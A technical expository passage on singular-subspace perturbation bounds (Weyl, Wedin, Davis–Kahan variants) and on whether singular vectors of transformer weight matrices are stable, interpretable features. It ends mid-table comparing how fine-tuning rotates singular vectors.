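Suppose W has singular values 10, 9.9 and 9.8, followed by 4 and smaller values, and ‖E‖ = 0.5. Take the first three as a block. By Weyl's inequality, the fourth singular value of Ŵ is at most 4.5, so the separation is at least 9.8 − 4.5 = 5.3. Wedin's theorem gives

sin θ ≤ 0.5/5.3 ≈ 0.094

so the left and right three-dimensional subspaces each turn by at most 5.4°. The subspace overlap is at least 1 − 0.094², or 0.991.

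No useful bound exists for the individual vectors, and this is not a weakness of the proof. Write the three singular values as 9.9 plus the entries of D = diag(0.1, 0, −0.1). For any 3 × 3 orthogonal matrix R, take

E = U₁(RDRᵀ − D)V₁ᵀ

The perturbation has norm at most 0.2, well within the allowed size. Adding it to W replaces D with RDRᵀ inside the block, so the new singular vectors are the columns of U₁R and V₁R. A perturbation this small can therefore turn the three vectors into any other orthonormal basis of their subspace without changing the subspace or any of the singular values.

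Taking the top two vectors as a block doesn't help, because the cut then falls inside the cluster. A perturbation of norm 0.06 can lower the second singular value to 9.84 and raise the third to 9.86. This changes the top two directions from u₁ and u₂ to u₁ and u₃, so the largest principal angle between the original and perturbed subspaces is 90° and their overlap drops to 0.5.

| Block | Gap below it | Guarantee for ‖E‖ = 0.5 | Guarantee exists for ‖E‖ below |
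|---|---|---|---|
| First vector | 0.1 | none | 0.05 |
| First two vectors | 0.1 | none | 0.05 |
| First three vectors | 5.8 | 5.4° | 2.9 |

A subspace cut in the middle of a cluster of singular values therefore has as weak a guarantee as a single vector from that cluster. The guarantee for the block of three comes from the drop in singular values from 9.8 to 4, not from the block's size. A cut-off at a round number of directions, or at some share of the matrix's squared norm, may well fall where there is no such drop.

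The guarantee for the block also means that an analyst can recover close versions of the old labelled directions by rotating the new ones, even if no new singular vector resembles an old one. According to Chen, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Methods for Data Science*, some orthogonal matrix R brings the new basis Û₁ to within √2 sin θ of the old basis U₁, measured by ‖Û₁R − U₁‖. In this example the distance is at most 0.13.

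### Bounds that use the gap of one matrix

In statistics the true matrix is usually unknown, and its eigenvalues enter an argument only as assumptions. A separation that mixes them with the eigenvalues of a random sample is awkward there, since it can be zero for some samples. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2015), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a bound that needs the gap of only one matrix. For a block of d consecutive eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, with gap g to the nearest eigenvalue outside,

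√(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_d) ≤ 2 min(√d‖E‖, ‖E‖_F)/g

Squaring the left side, dividing by d and subtracting the result from 1 gives the overlap. The minimum on the right is useful when the matrix is large and the block is small, because √d‖E‖ can then be much smaller than ‖E‖_F.

Their sharpness example also shows that no bound depending only on ‖E‖ and the gap can be useful once ‖E‖ exceeds half the gap. In its smallest version, W = diag(5, 3, 1) and Ŵ = diag(5, 2, 2.01). The middle eigenvalue of W is 3, with eigenvector e₂ and a gap of 2 on each side. The middle eigenvalue of Ŵ is 2.01, with eigenvector e₃. The perturbation has norm 1.01, just over half the gap, but it rotates the middle eigenvector by 90°.

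Davis and Kahan's paper also bounds sin 2θ using the gap of only one matrix. However, sin 2θ is small when θ is near either 0° or 90°. Yu and colleagues point out that bounding sin θ from it therefore requires further information, such as that θ is below 45°.

For singular subspaces the variant becomes

√(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_d) ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖E‖) min(√d‖E‖, ‖E‖_F)/G

where G is the smallest difference between the squared singular value at either edge of the block and that of its neighbour outside. This version works for any run of consecutive nonzero singular values, but it costs some precision. For the cluster of three, the right side is at most 0.44, compared with 0.16 from Wedin's theorem. The price rises further down the spectrum. If a block's singular values are a tenth of σ₁, the factor σ₁ makes the bound about ten times weaker than the usual 2√d‖E‖/g.

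A simulation by Yu and colleagues shows how loose both kinds of bound can be. They drew 1,000 samples in 200 dimensions from a distribution whose covariance matrix has ten eigenvalues of 2 and 190 of 1, then compared the top ten eigenvectors of the sample covariance with the true ones. Over 100 data sets, the median was 1.80 for the left side of the inequality, 7.30 for the new bound and 376 for the classical bound. In 25 of the data sets, the classical theorem gave no bound. The new bound is much tighter, but the left side combines ten sines and so can't exceed √10, or about 3.16, which means that neither median rules out any possible value. The true and estimated subspaces had an overlap of about 0.68, far above chance.

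Their toy example of the classical condition failing shows the same weakness. It changes diag(50, 40, 30, 20, 10) into diag(54, 37, 32, 23, 21), and the block is the second to fourth eigenvalues. The classical separation is zero because the new fifth eigenvalue, 21, lies inside the old block's range. The variant still applies, but it gives a bound of 2.5 on the root sum of squares of three sines, which can't exceed 1.73. The subspace spanned by the block's eigenvectors has not changed, since both matrices are diagonal with their entries in the same order.

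So a failed bound is not evidence that a direction has turned. For example, the earlier antisymmetric perturbation had a norm equal to the gap but turned the vectors by only 0.3°. Anyone who has both the original and perturbed matrices can measure the angle directly, so the theorems are more useful for changes not yet made, such as further fine-tuning with an update of limited size or rounding the weights to lower precision.

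### Separate bounds for left and right subspaces

Wedin's theorem gives one number for both sides, although a perturbation may turn the output directions much more than the input directions. The direct proof by Chen and colleagues shows how the two are linked. For the top k singular values,

sin θ_left ≤ (σ̂ₖ₊₁/σₖ) sin θ_right + ‖EV₁‖/σₖ

and the same holds with the sides exchanged and ‖EᵀU₁‖ in place of ‖EV₁‖. (Their final form replaces σ̂ₖ₊₁ with the Weyl bound σₖ₊₁ + ‖E‖.) If the remaining singular values are small, a turn on one side contributes little to the other. Inside a cluster the ratio is close to 1 and the sides are tightly linked, which fits the earlier finding that a small gap turns left and right vectors together.

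Cai and Zhang (2016), in *Rate-optimal perturbation bounds for singular subspaces with applications to high-dimensional statistics*, bound the two sides separately. They split E into four parts, according to whether the input and the output lie inside or outside the block. Let U₂ and V₂ contain the singular vectors of W outside the block, and define

- z₂₁ = ‖U₂ᵀEV₁‖, the strength with which E sends inputs in the block to outputs outside it;
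- z₁₂ = ‖U₁ᵀEV₂‖, the strength with which E sends inputs outside the block to outputs in it;
- α, the smallest singular value of U₁ᵀŴV₁, and β, the largest singular value of U₂ᵀŴV₂.

If α² > β² + min(z₁₂², z₂₁²), then

sin θ_left ≤ (αz₂₁ + βz₁₂)/(α² − β² − min(z₁₂², z₂₁²))

The bound for the right subspace is the same, but with z₂₁ and z₁₂ exchanged in the numerator. Both bounds closely resemble the first-order formula, (σᵢFⱼᵢ + σⱼFᵢⱼ)/(σᵢ² − σⱼ²), with norms of whole blocks in place of single entries.

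For example, suppose E has norm 0.5 and, in the cluster of three, only sends inputs in the block to outputs outside it. Then α = 9.8, β = 4, z₂₁ = 0.5 and z₁₂ = 0. The left subspace turns by at most 3.5° and the right one by at most 1.4°, whereas Wedin's and Weyl's results together allowed 5.4° for both. Cai and Zhang prove matching lower bounds, so a bound that uses only these four quantities can improve on theirs by at most a constant factor.

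The left and right singular subspaces differ most in stability when one dimension of the matrix is much larger than the other. For a low-rank p₁ × p₂ matrix with independent noise in its entries and strong enough singular values, the sine of the left angle is of order √p₁/σₖ and the sine of the right angle is of order √p₂/σₖ. In extreme cases, only one of the two subspaces can be recovered accurately. The W_in matrix of a GPT2-small MLP is 3,072 × 768, so by this scaling noise would rotate the neuron side about twice as far as the residual-stream side. This is only a rough estimate because the result assumes a low-rank matrix.

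### Random noise on low-rank matrices

The classical theorems cover the worst case, and the earlier estimate suggested that random noise disturbs singular vectors far less. O'Rourke and colleagues showed this with a 400 × 400 matrix of rank 2 whose singular values were 200 and 192. They added noise whose entries were +1 or −1 with equal probability. This noise has a norm of about 2√400 = 40, five times the gap between the singular values, so the classical bound on the sine of the angle between the old and new top singular vectors exceeds 1 and gives no information. Yet with high probability the sine was at most 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of less than 12°.

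The first-order formula gives the right scale here. The second singular vector mixes into the first by about (1/√2)/8 = 0.09. The 398 directions with singular value zero contribute 1/200 each, or √398/200 = 0.10 combined. Together these give a typical sine of about 0.13.

O'Rourke and colleagues turned this kind of behaviour into a theorem for matrices of rank r. If the noise has independent, bounded entries with mean zero, and the gap g between the first two singular values is above some constant, then with high probability

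sin θ ≤ C(√r/g + ‖E‖/σ₁ + ‖E‖²/(σ₁g))

for some constant C. The idea behind it is that W acts only within an r-dimensional space, so noise should disturb the order of its singular vectors roughly as an r-dimensional matrix would. The gap now divides √r instead of the much larger ‖E‖, while ‖E‖ itself is divided by the singular value.

In the simulation, however, the last term equals 40²/(200 · 8) = 1, so the theorem cannot explain the small angle. O'Rourke, Vu and Wang, in *Matrices with Gaussian noise*, later removed that term for normally distributed noise, but their bound has an extra logarithmic factor and a worse dependence on r. They also proved that the ‖E‖/σ₁ term is necessary up to constants. Wang then improved the dependence on the rank and covered any run of consecutive singular values whose gaps are large enough.

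These results show how the angle scales, but they can't be used to certify that the singular vectors of a particular weight matrix are stable. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 2, even Wang's version with explicit constants requires a gap of more than 10,000 times the standard deviation of a noise entry. In the simulation above, a gap of eight standard deviations was enough to keep the angle small. Both papers acknowledge that their proofs were not written to make the constants small.

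Fine-tuning updates aren't random noise in any case. Tran and Vu replace randomness with a quantity that one can compute for any E, the largest coupling |uᵢᵀEvⱼ| between leading singular vectors. Call it x. If the gap g below the k-th singular value is at least 4‖E‖ and at most σₖ/4, both the left and the right subspace satisfy

sin θ ≤ 24√2((‖E‖/σₖ) log(6σ₁/g) + r²x/g)

Here r is the number of singular values greater than half of σₖ. The bound is good when E barely couples the leading directions, but its constants are again large. The ‖E‖/σₖ term alone is smaller than the classical 2‖E‖/g only when σₖ is more than about 110 times the gap. The factor r² is also very large for a weight matrix with a hundred singular values of similar size.

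Wang's theorem for noise of general structure has friendlier constants. Let U and V contain all the singular vectors of W with nonzero singular values, and let L = ‖UᵀEV‖, the norm of the part of E that acts between these directions. If W has rank greater than k and the gap g below σₖ is at least 2L, then

sin θ ≤ 2√k(L/g + 2‖E‖²/(gσₖ)) + 2‖E‖/σₖ

Wang states this for random matrices, but a fixed matrix is a special case. With a top singular value of 10, a gap of 0.5, ‖E‖ = 0.2 and L = 0.02, the classical bound is 0.2/0.3, which allows a turn of 42°, while Wang's bound allows only 8.7°. This could be a real improvement for a low-rank product such as an OV matrix if the update acts mostly outside the directions the head already uses. If the update stays within those directions, L equals ‖E‖ and the improvement disappears.

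### What needs no gap

The map itself is stable whatever the gaps are, since ‖Ŵx − Wx‖ ≤ ‖E‖ for every unit vector x. The same goes for how well a few singular directions approximate the matrix. If P̂ is the projector onto the top k left singular vectors of Ŵ, then Drineas and Ipsen, in *Low-rank matrix approximations do not need a singular value gap*, show that

σₖ₊₁ ≤ ‖W − P̂W‖ ≤ σₖ₊₁ + 2‖E‖

The left side is the error of the best possible rank-k approximation. For the upper bound, replacing W with Ŵ changes the error by at most ‖E‖, because I − P̂ can't lengthen a vector. The error for Ŵ is σ̂ₖ₊₁, and by Weyl's inequality this exceeds σₖ₊₁ by at most another ‖E‖.

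With the cut inside the cluster, the subspace changed greatly but the approximation error barely changed. A perturbation of norm 0.06 replaced u₂ with u₃ among the top two directions, producing a principal angle of 90° between the old and new subspaces. The best rank-two approximation of W has an error of 9.8, and projecting W onto the new pair gives an error of 9.9, within the guaranteed limit of 9.92.

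An experiment that keeps only the top k directions of a weight matrix and finds that the model still works is therefore no evidence that those directions are stable. Drineas and Ipsen do prove one link back to the subspace, for projectors P of rank k when k is less than half the number of rows of W. The largest principal angle θ between the range of P and the top-k left subspace satisfies

σₖ sin θ ≤ ‖W − PW‖

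The inequality therefore guarantees a small angle only if the error is small compared with σₖ. For the pair cut from the cluster, the error and σ₂ are both 9.9, so the inequality allows any angle up to 90°.

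## Reading single singular vectors of trained transformers as features

In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black of Conjecture, an AI company, proposed a simple way to interpret a language model's weights. They took the singular vectors of an OV or MLP matrix that lie in the residual stream, multiplied each by the unembedding matrix (which turns a stream vector into a score for every token), and listed the highest-scoring tokens. In GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers and a 1,024-dimensional stream, many of these lists had an obvious theme. One head in layer 22 had separate singular vectors for written things, recordings, newspapers and Twitter. They judged about 70 to 80 per cent of the top 50 singular vectors in the later layers to be highly interpretable.

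The same procedure found no themes in random Gaussian matrices, which served as a control. So training had put semantic structure into the matrices, but this doesn't show that the structure aligns with individual singular vectors. The head with the newspapers and the recordings deals with one broad topic, so a mixture of its singular vectors might well produce a list of related tokens too. Random mixtures of neighbouring singular vectors from the same matrix would have been a stricter control.

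### How close the singular values of an OV matrix are

One reader objected that the singular values looked too close together. In the published plot, nearly all the values of an OV matrix seemed to be about 10 or about 0. If so, the matrix would determine the span of the singular vectors in the first group but almost nothing about the individual vectors. The reply was that the plot was misleading because it included values past the 64th, although the head's rank is only 64. On a logarithmic scale, the drop after the 64th value made differences among the earlier values hard to see. When only the first 64 values were plotted, they decayed roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none seemed very close to its neighbours.

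If the values fall from 10 to 0.6 in 63 steps of equal ratio, each is exp(−ln(10/0.6)/63) ≈ 0.956 times the one before, so neighbours differ by roughly 4.4 per cent. The starting value of 10 is only a reading from the old plot, but a different start changes the gap little. Starting at 5 would give 3.3 per cent, and at 20, 5.4 per cent.

An even spacing in ratios is not an even spacing in size, however, and the perturbation bounds depend on the absolute gap. Once the norm of an update exceeds half the gap, the update can make two neighbours exchange ranks, so no guarantee for the single vector survives:

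| Position | Singular value | Gap to nearest neighbour | ‖E‖ above which nothing is guaranteed | As a share of ‖W‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 2.2% |
| 32nd | 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.055 | 0.55% |
| 64th | 0.6 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.14% |

The reply is therefore fair for the first few vectors but less convincing for later ones. An update whose norm is one per cent of the matrix's leaves some guarantee of stability for the top vector but none for the 32nd.

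An update that resembled random noise would do far less damage. By the earlier estimate, neighbours turn a vector by about 7° when the noise entries are a tenth of the gap. For the 32nd vector this means entries of about 0.011, and noise of that size in a 1,024-dimensional stream has a norm of about 0.7, or 7 per cent of ‖W‖. The 960 directions with singular value zero would bring the total turn to about 11°. (A real update can't be noise of this kind, because the product W_O W_V always has rank at most 64, so the figure is only a yardstick.)

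The smallest gaps may be much smaller than the average. If the gaps vary as Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues found in their small transformer, where close singular values repel each other, the closest of the 63 neighbouring pairs would typically be about an eighth of the average distance apart. Those two values would differ by only about half a per cent, which would be hard to see at a glance in a plot of all 64.

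MLP matrices have many more singular values, which follow a power law according to the same reply. If σᵢ is proportional to i^(−a), the relative gap at position i is about a/i. With a = 0.5, the gap falls from 5 per cent at the tenth value to 0.5 per cent at the hundredth. Millidge and Black found that the MLP singular vectors became uninterpretable by about the hundredth. They suggested that the MLPs store little meaning there, or that token lists fail to show it. A third possibility is that vectors with close singular values have mixed, which could make them look meaningless even if the subspace they span did not. Mixing is also a concern for *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, which treats the rank-one terms of MLP matrices as units across the GPT-2 family and measures how much each contributes to a prediction.

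### Where trained spectra look random

If an m × n matrix with m ≤ n has independent random entries of standard deviation w, the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory places nearly all its singular values between w(√n − √m) and w(√n + √m). Weight matrices follow this law before training, so later departures from it are evidence of learning.

Single vectors whose singular values lie in the range predicted by the law, often called the bulk, tend to be unstable. In a square matrix, n singular values share the range from 0 to 2w√n, so neighbours are on average 2w/√n apart. Noise with entries a tenth the size of this gap, w/(5√n), turns a typical vector by about 7°. For n = 1,024, such noise has entries of size w/160, or about 0.6 per cent of a typical weight.

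Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared this law with the weights of three language models (BERT, Llama-8B and a Pythia model). The query, key and value matrices had many singular values above the bulk, while those of the attention-output matrices were mostly inside it. Pythia's MLP matrices had some singular values below the bulk as well as above it.

To test whether the outliers are related to learned features, Staats and colleagues compared each right singular vector with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the layer's input activations and recorded its highest cosine with any of them. In an MLP matrix of BERT, this maximum exceeded 0.5 for singular values outside the bulk and was considerably lower inside it. A cosine above 0.5 is a substantial overlap in this 768-dimensional input space, where a random vector's best match among 768 orthogonal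 directions has an absolute cosine of only about 0.12.

They also deleted singular values a tenth at a time and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Deleting the largest tenth did the most harm. In Pythia's MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more harm than deleting groups from the middle. The smallest values mattered especially after fine-tuning. Deleting them from BERT before fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions hardly reduced accuracy, but deleting them after fine-tuning reduced it sharply. According to the later conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

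Directions outside the bulk are thus better candidates for features, and they are also more likely to be individually stable because singular values are sparser there. But two outlying singular values can still be close together, which can make their individual singular vectors unstable. Deleting a tenth of the spectrum removes a subspace of dozens of dimensions, so it can't show whether any single vector in that subspace is meaningful.

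These attention spectra are for the separate factors, with all heads stacked together, and a single head's QK or OV product has different singular vectors. A random-looking spectrum also doesn't prove that the vectors are random, because training could rotate a matrix's singular vectors without changing its singular values. That may be why the attention-output matrices look close to random even though Millidge and Black found clear themes in OV products.

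### Features and singular vectors in a toy model

Nobody knows the true features of a real model in advance, so it is hard to check whether singular vectors match them. For this reason, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, built a toy model with known features. Each token is a sum of feature vectors. The basic setting has 20 features in 10 dimensions. Each feature appears with a fixed probability and, when present, has a random strength between 0 and 1.

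Training has two aims. The feature vectors must allow the model to reconstruct which features were present, and a single attention head must attend to tokens for the right reasons. If fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the attending token and gⱼ that of feature j in the other token, the target score is

Σ Tᵢⱼ fᵢ gⱼ

The target scores Tᵢⱼ set how strongly the head should weight each pair of features. The head computes its own scores with a QK matrix and learns to match the attention pattern that the target scores would produce.

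Without the head, the 20 features form ten pairs of opposite vectors, one pair per dimension. With a head whose attention depends on one query feature and one key feature, both features become orthogonal to all the others. The head's QK matrix then has one large singular value, and the corresponding left and right singular vectors match the query and key features, respectively.

The match extends to many pairs. In a run with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, all 40 features aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values reflected the target scores. In a smaller run, the features aligned one at a time, starting with the most important. The first left singular vector reached its final direction around step 1,500 and the second around step 4,000, after which the second feature also shifted abruptly. Franco and colleagues attribute this shift to a penalty for interference.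 Their third theorem shows that once the first pair is aligned, the next pair becomes orthogonal to it, provided this does not reduce attention accuracy.

When the head has fewer dimensions than pairs of interest, the least important pairs all end up on the singular vector with the smallest singular value. In a head with five dimensions and ten pairs, most singular vectors therefore still have a single meaning, but the last one has several.

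### What the alignment theorems cover

The first theorem considers a head that cares about one pair, x₁ in the query and y₁ in the key. Let the columns of X be all the features that can occur in the query token and those of Y all the features that can occur in the key tokens, and write Σ_X = XXᵀ and Σ_Y = YYᵀ. Then the best possible QK matrix is

W_QK = α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

for some positive number α. Its left singular vector is proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x₁, which is x₁ corrected for its correlations with other features. If the features spread equally in all directions, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector is exactly x₁.

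The proof compares the trained head with a "teacher" head that has this matrix. The training loss is lowest when the two attention patterns agree on every input, and two softmaxes agree only when their scores differ by a constant. If D is the difference between the two matrices, then rᵀD(sⱼ − s₁) = 0 for every query token r and every pair of keys. Multiplying this equation by r and by the key differences, then averaging, shows that the product of D with an invertible matrix on each side is zero, so D is zero.

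The teacher has rank one by definition, so the theorem shows that training recovers a rank-one target. Such a target has only one nonzero singular value. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where two nonzero singular values are close.

The second theorem covers features that do not spread equally. Write Σ_X = (N/D)(I + E_X), where N is now the number of features and D the number of dimensions, and define E_Y in the same way. The norm of E_X measures the unevenness, or anisotropy. Up to a constant, the best QK matrix is x₁y₁ᵀ plus an error, and Franco and colleagues show that the norm of this error is at most

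τ = 4‖E_X‖‖E_Y‖ + 2‖E_X‖ + 2‖E_Y‖

The matrix x₁y₁ᵀ has singular values 1 and 0, so by Wedin's theorem the sine of the angle between singular vector and feature is at most τ/(1 − τ). If both sides have the same anisotropy c, then τ = 4c² + 4c. The bound says something only when τ is below ½, since it otherwise allows any angle, and this requires

c < (√1.5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.11

A more direct argument gives a much tighter bound. By the first theorem, the singular vector u is proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x₁, so x₁ is proportional to (I + E_X)u = u + E_X u. Since u is a unit vector and E_X u has length at most c, the angle θ between u and x₁ satisfies sin θ ≤ c for every c below 1. At c = 0.11, this limits the angle to about 6°, compared with about 73° under the published bound.

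Even this falls far short of real models. Franco and colleagues estimated the anisotropy c of GPT-2 using sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that express activations as sums of many candidate features. They found values between 10 and 55, depending on the layer, so neither bound applies to GPT-2.

They therefore tested larger anisotropies directly by freezing the toy model's features, stretching them along one random direction until c reached 50, and training only the head. The mean cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. But the test scores each feature by its best match among all ten singular vectors, and in ten dimensions a random direction's best match already averages about 0.61, so the result beats chance by less than it first appears.

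The stretching also makes the features more similar to each other. At c = 50, a feature that originally had 10 per cent of its squared length along the stretched direction has 85 per cent there. A single singular vector near that direction can then be the best match for several features.

In another respect, the test was harsher than necessary. At c = 50, the stretched direction contains 85 per cent of the features' total squared length in the ten-dimensional toy model. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the most crowded direction contains only about 7 per cent of the total, even at c = 55. The same value of c is therefore a milder distortion in GPT-2, at least if the other directions are reasonably even.

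By the first theorem, x₁ is proportional to Σ_X u, so multiplying the singular vector by Σ_X should recover the feature. This correction improved the match considerably in the toy model. In a real model, it requires an estimate of Σ_X, and hence some prior knowledge of how the features are distributed.

### What equal importance would do

In every experiment with several feature pairs, the pairs differed in importance. The standard setting has four pairs with target scores of 24, 21, 18 and 15, and the run with 20 pairs uses scores from 26 down to 7 in steps of 1. Franco and colleagues chose the standard spacing so that attention would differ enough after the softmax. Because the singular values reflect the target scores, this spacing also leaves a gap between each vector's singular value and the others.

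Suppose instead that two pairs have the same target score T and that their features are orthonormal. The ideal QK matrix contains the terms

T(x₁y₁ᵀ + x₂y₂ᵀ)

Here the two singular values are equal. The head still responds to each pair separately, since a query with x₁ and a key with y₂ produce a score of zero. But the decomposition could equally return (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 as left singular vectors. Small errors left over from training would determine which basis it returns, and another training run would probably lead to a different basis of the same plane.

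Best-match scores would partly hide the problem. In a randomly rotated basis of the plane, the best match for x₁ has an average cosine of 0.90, and with four equally important pairs the average is still 0.78. A mean cosine above 0.75 could therefore come from a four-dimensional block whose singular vectors have no individual meaning.

This situation seems likely to be common in real heads, though its frequency is unknown. For instance, there is no obvious reason why a head that copies names would respond much more strongly to one common name than to another.

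### Sparse attention in GPT-2 and Pythia

For real models, Franco and colleagues test a consequence of alignment between features and singular vectors, not the alignment itself. The attention score is a sum of one term per singular direction. If features align with singular vectors and the head attends because of one or two features, one or two terms should make up most of the score. Attention depends on how a token's score compares with the others, so they decompose the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

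The test uses indirect object identification, a standard task in which a model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, the test covered 12 heads known to matter for the task, on one prompt. The decomposition became sparser during training, and by the end one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full relative score. GPT-2, tested on 128 prompts, also needed few terms in most cases. This way of counting somewhat overstates sparsity, because negative terms lower the total that the chosen terms have to reach.

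The sparsity disappeared in a control that randomly rotated the whole set of left and right singular vectors while keeping the singular values. The largest terms also often belonged to some of the smallest singular values, which rules out the simple explanation that a few large singular values dominate the sum and produce the same pattern without any alignment.

Singular vectors with small singular values mix easily with the many directions whose singular value is zero. Given the second observation, the directions that matter most for a head's attention may therefore be among those most sensitive to a weight update.

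The control shows that the singular vectors are special compared with mixtures of all of them, but not compared with mixtures of only those with close singular values. A full rotation mixes vectors across these close groups as well as within them, so it can't test the groups separately. If a feature lay in the span of four vectors with close singular values, without lining up with any one of them, its contribution would spread over at most four of the 64 terms. The decomposition would still look sparse, and the full rotation would remove the sparsity, as it did in the experiment.

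Rotating the singular vectors only within blocks of close singular values, with the same rotation on the left and the right, would test whether each feature lies on a single singular vector. Such a rotation hardly changes the matrix. For two neighbouring singular values 4.4 per cent apart, the norm of the change is at most 4.4 per cent of the larger value. If each feature lay on one singular vector, the number of terms needed to express it would rise from one to as many as the block contains. If the features had no special relation to the individual vectors, the typical number would stay about the same. The reported count of one to four terms fits either case.

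Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, used the same vectors to trace why a head attends to a token. They split the output of every earlier component along the head's singular vectors and removed the most influential pieces until the attention fell below a threshold. Most of the resulting signals used a single singular direction. A language model then described each signal, and a judge model tested whether the description fitted the contexts that activate the signal better than it fitted random contexts. By this criterion, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B.

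These numbers show that the singular basis is useful for tracing. They are weaker evidence that it is the right basis, because the method excludes directions between two singular vectors. The test also compares a signal's contexts with random contexts, not with the contexts of a neighbouring or mixed direction.

### Interventions on single directions

Ahmad and colleagues changed what a model does along individual singular directions. They first learned a weight between 0 and 1 for every singular direction in GPT2-small, with a penalty that pushes the weights towards zero. On indirect object identification, about 9 per cent of the directions were enough for an exact-match score of 0.77 against the full model. These directions reproduced the model's outputs much better than those with the largest singular values or a random selection did.

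They then assigned roles to single directions in the QK matrix of head 6 in layer 9. The first responds to the first token of a sequence. The seventh gives names an average score of 3.5 and action words such as "went" an average of −4.4. The twenty-eighth gives high scores to names in general, usually higher at their first mention. These roles are based on observed scores, which show what a direction responds to but not whether a nearby mixture of directions would respond in the same way.

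The causal test concerns pronouns. In prompts such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", the model should continue with "he". Several output directions of OV matrices point towards gendered pronouns. For each of these, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the amount that the head reads from the prompt with the average for the opposite gender, and added the resulting change to the final stream vector. They repeated this with the change multiplied by various factors:

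| Factor | Predictions flipped from "he" to "she" | Predictions flipped from "she" to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

At its natural size, the change reversed most "he" predictions but few "she" predictions. Editing only the masculine directions reversed just 8.9 per cent of the "he" predictions. The results at larger factors are less informative because each edit adds a vector that points towards certain pronouns right before the model scores its tokens, so a large enough multiple is almost certain to raise those pronouns' scores.

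The experiment shows that these directions influence the prediction, but not that the singular vectors are special. A mixture of a pronoun direction and its neighbour would also have an effect, which would shrink as the angle between the mixture and the pronoun direction grew. Only an edit to a whole block of close singular values is nearly independent of the basis chosen within that block.

Ahmad and colleagues do not report checking the gaps between singular values, but they print enough of the values for a reader to examine the gaps in two heads. They acknowledge that they assume, without formal justification, a link between singular directions and meaningful subroutines.

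In head 7 of layer 9, the top two singular values are 9.23 and 8.87. The first output direction favours "they" and "their", and the second favours "he" and "his". The singular values differ by 0.36, or about 4 per cent, which is close to the average gap in Millidge and Black's replotted spectrum. A symmetric coupling of 0.18, about 2 per cent of the matrix's norm, would turn both vectors by 22.5°. The vector labelled "he" would then have a component of 0.92 along its old direction and 0.38 along the one labelled "they".

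Head 9 of layer 10 has top singular values of 9.15 and 7.87, a gap of 14 per cent, so the same coupling would turn its top vector by only about 8°. But both output directions favour "she" and "her", and the head reads gender along both of the matching input directions. The average amount read differs between masculine and feminine prompts by 0.93 along the first input direction and by 0.75 along the second. So although the top singular vector is fairly stable, the gender difference that the head reads does not lie along either vector. Within the plane of the two input directions, it points about 39° away from the first singular vector and 51° away from the second.

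## Whether fine-tuning rotates singular vectors

Fine-tuning is the simplest case for the perturbation bounds, because the pretrained matrix W and the fine-tuned matrix Ŵ share the same coordinates. Anyone who has both matrices can compute the update E, the gaps and the angles, but published studies disagree about whether fine-tuning rotates the leading singular vectors.

### Two opposite findings

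Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, compared 32 pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions. The 14 vision models were fine-tuned on ImageNet classification. The 18 language models, mostly relatives of BERT, were fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For the MLP matrices, the researchers plotted the cosine between same-index singular vectors before and after fine-tuning, covering the top 30 vectors and, in an appendix, the top 200. The leading vectors stayed closely aligned with their pretrained counterparts. Alignment was weaker for lower-ranked vectors and in deeper layers. It was even stronger in attention matrices than in MLP matrices.

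Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, report the opposite for Meta's language model LLaMA3-8B. They fine-tuned all its weights on Commonsense170K, a pool of questions from eight commonsense reasoning benchmarks, and applied the same measure to query, key, value and MLP matrices from randomly chosen layers. The top singular vectors became nearly orthogonal to the ones they had before fine-tuning, while the rest stayed similar. The top singular values also grew, and the others hardly changed.

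The two studies disagree about how stability changes from the leading singular vectors to the trailing ones: it falls in the first study and rises in the second. A fall would be expected if the gaps between singular values narrow and the update is spread over many directions. A query matrix of LLaMA3-8B has 4,096 singular values, so most neighbouring values must be very close together. Vectors with such closely spaced values can keep both their direction and their index only if the update barely acts on them, so the update in the second study must have acted almost entirely on the leading directions.

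### What a low same-index cosine can mean

A same-index cosine near zero has several possible causes, and in some of them nothing has left the old leading subspace:

| What happened | Same-index cosines | Best match with any old vector | Overlap of the leading subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vectors exchanged ranks | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Two vectors mixed equally | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1 |
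| Sixteen vectors mixed equally | 0.25 for all | 0.25 for all | 1 |
| A new direction entered at the top | 0, 0 | near 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| New directions replaced both vectors | 0, 0 | near 0, near 0 | 0 |

(The last column compares the top 16 vectors in the third row and the top two in the others. A "new direction" here is one spread thinly over many low-ranked old vectors.)

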